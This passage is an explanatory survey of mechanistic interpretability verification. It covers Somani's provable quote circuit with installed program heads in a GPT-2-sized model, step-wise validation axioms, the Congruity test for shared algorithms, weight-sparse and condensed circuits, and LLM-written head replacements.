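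Somani tried this on a quote-tracking circuit and a bracket-counting circuit, both based on OpenAI's work with weight-sparse models. He supplied the domain and the restricted language for the programs. The solver proved the bracket program equivalent to its surrogate over the whole bounded domain. The quote program fitted all its examples but then failed on the input `!`, `"`, `!`.

The only quotation mark in that input is a double one, so the program's double quote looks like the right answer for the task, and the circuit's single quote looks like a mistake. But the program still describes the circuit incorrectly, and someone who relied on it would have missed the circuit's mistake.

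The surrogate adds little on a small domain, because proving that it matches the circuit everywhere requires the circuit's output on every input, and those outputs are enough to compare the program with the circuit directly. If the surrogate is compared with the circuit on only a sample of inputs, the solver's proof applies to the surrogate and may not carry over to the circuit.

Large surrogates could also be hard to check. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different answers is NP-complete. Somani considers extracting a program weaker than installing one in the model, but useful when changing the model is undesirable or when a researcher wants to test an explanation first.

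### Equal answers, different steps

Even if a program matches a network on every input in a domain, the two may compute their answers in different ways. This difference matters for predicting what the network will do on other inputs, or after a change to one of its parts.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for comparing a program with a network step by step. A researcher first divides both into the same number of steps. One translation turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another turns the symbols back into activations.

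| Condition | What must match after each step |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The internal states, when program and network both start from the input |
| Component equivalence | The internal states, when the program starts from the network's state one step earlier |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer, when the program has done all the steps so far |
| Component replaceability | The network's final answer, when the program has done only this step |

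Each condition allows a failure rate *ε*. Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because their errors can add up. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, each step is 95% accurate, but the whole program could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x* or not *y*", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

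According to the analysis, the first layer turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula under different assignments, in effect trying all the possibilities, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler description, each neuron has a set of assignments and becomes active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses *decision trees*, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. These can also describe neurons that become less active when a certain assignment satisfies the formula. The table gives upper limits on the failure rates.

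| Comparison | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| The network's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Comparing only final answers would favor the simple description, although it predicts what happens inside the network much less accurately than the decision trees do. The decision trees aren't exact either, but their 18.2% failure rate is less serious than it sounds, because a formula counts as a failure if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If errors in different neurons were independent, each neuron would be wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas.

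This validation is statistical, so every failure rate is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, estimated from randomly generated formulas. For the first layer, the program's clauses matched the network's on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two parts of a clause. This puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.004%, but doesn't prove that no formula fails.

The result also depends on how the researcher translates activations into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a model that adds modulo 113. The explanation passed every condition when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they instead compared the values at the second step, rounded to one decimal place, the failure rate at that step was 100%. The first comparison may be reasonable because it ignores only differences that never affect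 an answer, but it weakens the test of the internal steps.

Running all 113² = 12,769 inputs would give exact failure rates for modular addition, but the 2-SAT formulas are far too numerous for this.

### When two networks share an interpretation

Several circuits can explain the same network, so matching a program to a circuit may not identify a unique algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify that algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

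The *Congruity* test compares two networks by sampling variants of each, since nobody can examine every variant. It creates the variants by changing components that don't affect a network's behaviour on the task. It then checks whether the internal representations of two variants of the same network resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other network. The test measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If the networks share an algorithm, variants of the same network should be closer to each other only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If they are always closer, the score is 0.

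Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP algorithms for the task and compiled them into transformers. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two use counting to detect duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

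Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. Accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished these models, but not all of them were perfect, so some may also have given different answers.

The test also gave plausible results on larger language models. On the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored high within each family (0.73 and 0.92 on average) but only 0.13 across families. This is consistent with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

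A high score could let researchers study a small model in place of a larger one, but it is weaker evidence than a proof. The score depends on which variants the test samples and on whether researchers correctly identified the components that don't matter. Two networks could also run the same algorithm but represent its intermediate results in ways that no linear map connects, and the test could then wrongly classify their algorithms as different.

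## Building a provable circuit into a GPT-2-sized model

Somani's largest experiment uses a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, which he had already retrained with sparsemax, LeakyReLU and no normalisation. He wanted to prove that one small circuit in this model chooses the right closing quotation mark and another the right closing bracket. He first looked for circuits that ordinary training had produced. When that failed, he built one for quotation marks.

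### Three rounds of searching

A circuit chosen because it is right on a set of prompts will always look good on those prompts, so Somani tested each chosen circuit on new ones. He used each test set for only one test, then added its prompts to the set for choosing circuits and generated new test prompts for the next round.

| Round | Prompts for choosing | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
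|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 3 | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Before the third round, Somani preregistered a new selection rule that preferred the circuit with the largest worst-case margin over the one with the fewest edges. The bracket circuit passed this time, but only after growing to 340 edges. Its 158 nodes match the model's full count of 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the embedding and the logits, so the search had removed connections but no components. The quote circuit had 17 edges and got one double-quote prompt wrong.

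A score of 255 out of 256 is excellent by the usual standards of circuit research, but a single miss rules out a proof of equivalence. Even a perfect score on a fresh test is fairly weak evidence of exactness, because a circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 on average still has about a 61% chance of getting 256 random prompts right.

Both tasks require the model to find the opening symbol and copy its type to the end, and they differ mainly in their symbols. Somani concludes that the gap between 17 edges and 340 comes from how this model spreads the two behaviours over its components, not from the difficulty of the tasks. That is plausible, but the result covers only one trained model and one search method, and nobody has proved that the model contains no smaller exact bracket circuit.

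Somani then combined the 1,280 distinct prompts from the third round, 640 for each type of quote, into a fixed domain. He set out to make a circuit that is right on all of them, and stopped looking for one that would pass on new prompts.

### Retraining routed around the programs

The quote circuit used two attention heads, 7.11 (layer 7, head 11) and 9.0 (layer 9, head 0). For each head, Somani searched through simple rules about token identities and positions. He accepted a rule only if the circuit's decisions matched exactly on the whole domain. The rules replaced the heads' queries and keys, but the heads kept their *V* and *O* matrices, which determine what they copy.

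With the programs installed, the full model got 23 prompts wrong. Somani retrained the whole model to try to fix this. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each fell short of exact agreement. After he fixed a bug and added a training signal for the full model's answers, the model got every prompt right. But he could then remove both programs without changing any of its decisions. Extra penalties reduced the model's margins when the programs were absent but didn't change its answers.

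Training can correct a model's answer without making the model rely on the program. Suppose the margin of the right answer on some prompt is *b* + *gp*, where *p* is the program's signal, *g* scales that signal, and *b* is the contribution of the rest of the model. With *b* = −0.2, *g* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, the margin is −0.05 and the answer is wrong. Training can increase the margin to 0.3 by raising either *g* to 1 or *b* to 0.15. If it raises *b*, the answer is right even without the program. An objective that measures only the answer doesn't favour either change.

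Somani had met the same problem in his 8,000-parameter model. He solved it there by training with the programs removed, both one at a time and all together, and by extracting the circuit again whenever a new route appeared. This process ended after a limited number of rounds in the small model, but the same kind of training didn't work at GPT-2 scale.

### The backup route was already there

Somani then checked whether retraining had created the bypass. He set heads 7.11 and 9.0 to zero in the original model, before installing any programs. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%. Most of the bypass therefore existed from the start, and retraining only had to extend it to the other 24 prompts.

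With the entire selected circuit set to zero, the model still gave 710 correct answers, not many more than the 640 it would get by always giving the same answer. The backup route evidently shares components with the circuit, most likely the first MLP layer, whose output other heads can also read.

In his essay *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Somani predicts that formal search will find a concrete counterexample if a bypass exists. In this experiment, ordinary ablation revealed the bypass. A proof about a circuit doesn't cover routes outside that circuit, and encoding the whole model for a solver was infeasible.

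### Training only what disappears with the programs

Somani's solution, which he calls *causally constrained calibration*, is to train only parameters that have no effect once the programs are removed. He froze all the others and recorded their hashes before and after training so anyone can check that they didn't change.

Program head *h* adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$o_h(x)=\Big(\sum_j a_{hj}(x)\,r_j\Big)V_hO_h.$$

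Here $r_j$ is the stream at position *j*, and the weights $a_{hj}$ come from the fixed rule. The trainable parameters *θ* are the matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$, or just a scale on their output. Let *L* stand for removing the programs, which means setting every $o_h$ to zero. Since *θ* affects the model only through $o_h$,

$$L\,M_{\theta}(x)=L\,M_{\theta_0}(x)\quad\text{for every input } x,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the values before training.

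Training cannot create a new bypass. If it did, then on some prompt the model without its programs would be wrong before training and right after it, and the two sides of the equation would differ. This argument covers every possible input, not just the 1,280 prompts, and doesn't require a solver. In the example above, training can change *g* but not *b*, so removing the program always brings back the wrong answer.

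Calibration can still change how the frozen later layers respond to the programs, but any such effect starts from a program's output and disappears when that output is removed. The old backup route, however, remains in the model unchanged, because the method freezes it along with everything else.

Somani tried three sets of trainable parameters, starting with the smallest.

| Trained parameters | Perplexity | Full model right | Right without the programs |
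|---|---|---|---|
| One scale per program | 25.67 | 1,280 | 1,256 |
| One scale per channel | 25.72 | 1,280 | 1,256 |
| Matrices *V* and *O* | 25.57 | 1,280 | 1,256 |

Adjusting two numbers corrected all 23 errors. Somani kept the version with trained matrices because it had the lowest perplexity. That perplexity was about 3.6% higher than the model's 24.67 before he installed the programs, well within the 16% increase he had allowed. He didn't test the model's general abilities in any other way.

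The last two columns also show that the correctness of the full model's answer depends on the programs for only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. In the circuit alone, which lacks the backup route, removing head 7.11 reduces the score from 1,280 to 640.

Somani's preregistered test required each program head to matter individually, but removing head 9.0 changed no decisions. He replaced the test and disclosed the change, arguing that calibration shouldn't create a dependence that the frozen model never had. The argument is reasonable, but it means that one of the final criteria was not preregistered.

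### A proof without a search

Somani extracted the circuit again on the full domain. The new circuit does not include head 9.0 and has only three edges: from the embedding to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 7.11, and from head 7.11 to the logits. All four properties hold for this circuit.

| Property or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | 1,280 of 1,280 prompts |
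| Edge necessity | 640 witnesses for each of the three edges |
| Robustness | Proved for disturbances of up to 0.01 per coordinate |
| Certified radius | Smallest 0.01515, median 0.0226, largest 0.0364 |
| Total time | 66.61 seconds |

The constant that replaced the standard deviation near the full model's output is about 0.303, and the certificate allows each coordinate to move by about 3% of that.

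The solver had nothing left to search. Once the prompt is fixed, the verifier can work through the circuit with exact fractions:

1. The embedding is a list of known numbers.
2. Each neuron in the MLP layer receives a known input, and its sign determines which linear case applies. At exactly zero, both cases give zero.
3. The program chooses positions from the prompt, so the attention weights are constants and no query-key products remain.
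4. There is no normalisation, so everything after that is linear.

The result is one exact logit for each type of quote, and comparing the two shows whether equivalence holds for that prompt. The verifier repeats the calculation without each edge to find witnesses, and uses the certified-radius formula for robustness. Multiplying out the fixed matrices took 16 seconds. Evaluating the prompts took another 51 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds each.

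In effect, the verification enumerates inputs in exact arithmetic and uses a formula to cover the continuous disturbances. It doesn't rely on a solver's main advantage, which is reasoning about inputs that nobody has listed. The construction succeeded in making a circuit in a model of this size simple enough for exact calculation.

Somani's proof concerns the calibrated circuit, so it doesn't show that the original heads followed the program or that the original model had a three-edge circuit. It compares only the two quotation marks, not the full vocabulary. Somani has no bracket proof at this size and doesn't claim to have verified the whole language model. Outside the domain, a solver found a synthetic input of at most three tokens on which the property fails, and he recorded it to show the limit of the claim.

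### Starting with sparse weights

Somani points out that his circuit has the same outline as the one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where an early MLP layer also detects the quote and a later head copies its type. The OpenAI team got its small circuits by constraining the whole model during training. After every step, it kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels.

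At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. The quote circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Sparse models should give a solver far fewer terms, and Somani suggests combining these models with program heads. An exact proof would need further work, because the sparse models still use softmax and GELU and the team extracted circuits by average loss.

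Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and it doesn't expect the method to produce the most capable models.

To study ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In one test, the prompt contained a double quote. The team changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar intervention on another task had a weaker effect, and the team calls these results preliminary.

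### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can be small and readable without showing how its model works. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories and described the results in a forum post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the researcher then invented a nonsense task, in which a sentence had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The pruning method found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she".

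Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always named one male and one female character, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts in which both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did, and they assigned almost no probability to the right answer on those same-gender prompts.

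A shortcut circuit of this kind could be correctly proved equivalent to a reference program on the mixed-gender prompts. Only a comparison with the full model on a wider set of prompts would reveal the problem. Somani's audit also makes a comparison with the full model, but only within his domain.

The researcher blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Part of the problem is that pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation step then enlarges what is left, so a weak signal can decide the answer. Somani's model has no normalisation, so it avoids this distortion. But he sets removed components to zero, as the researcher did, and the researcher suspects that using their average values instead would have given more faithful circuits.

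The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the sparse models' nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Condensing a circuit after training

A small circuit can be made from a pretrained model, without training from scratch. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) repeatedly removes the model's least important edges. After each cut, the method trains a small set of added weights, called a *low-rank adapter*, so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%.

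The experiments covered four tasks on eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those from the strongest published method that leaves the weights unchanged, and on average they were about eight times smaller. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32. Senthil Kumar could test every subset of the edges in 19 circuits, and 11 of these had no smaller subset that met the accuracy requirement.

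Senthil Kumar froze all the original weights, whereas Somani retrained just the *V* and *O* matrices of the two program heads. But only Somani's method rules out a new bypass, because removing the programs also removes the parameters he trained. Senthil Kumar's adapter can reroute the computation through any remaining edges. A condensed circuit may also be wrong on some prompts, because its accuracy only has to fall within a tolerance.

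Condensing a behaviour before installing a program might help with brackets, which Somani's search could not confine to a few heads. Somani suggests that further training may be needed to move spread-out behaviours into a symbolic module. But condensation might not work, since in GPT-2 small it left 453 edges for subject-verb agreement, while the search that didn't change the weights left 240.

### Programs judged by average quality

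Hayes and colleagues also replaced attention heads with programs, but they aimed for breadth rather than exactness. They had a language model write 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150. They judged the replacements by perplexity and by accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, and found that they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy.

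To check that the choice of program matters, Hayes and colleagues also installed programs of the wrong kind, such as a grammatical rule in a head that mostly attends to the first word. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. The right programs did much better, but so did deleting the heads, which makes deletion the harder baseline to beat. On the benchmarks, GPT-2 scored almost the same with heads deleted as with the right programs in their place, until about half the heads were deleted or replaced. In TinyLlama, the scores stayed close up to about a third.

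Somani's acceptance test is much stricter, since one wrong decision among the 1,280 prompts rejects a program. It is also much narrower, covering only two heads and one task. Hayes and colleagues tested their programs on ordinary text, but an average result can't guarantee the answer to any particular prompt. Both experiments also show why a successful replacement needs to be compared with deletion. Somani's full model gets 98.1% of its prompts right with neither program in place, so correct answers alone would have been poor evidence that the programs contributed to them.
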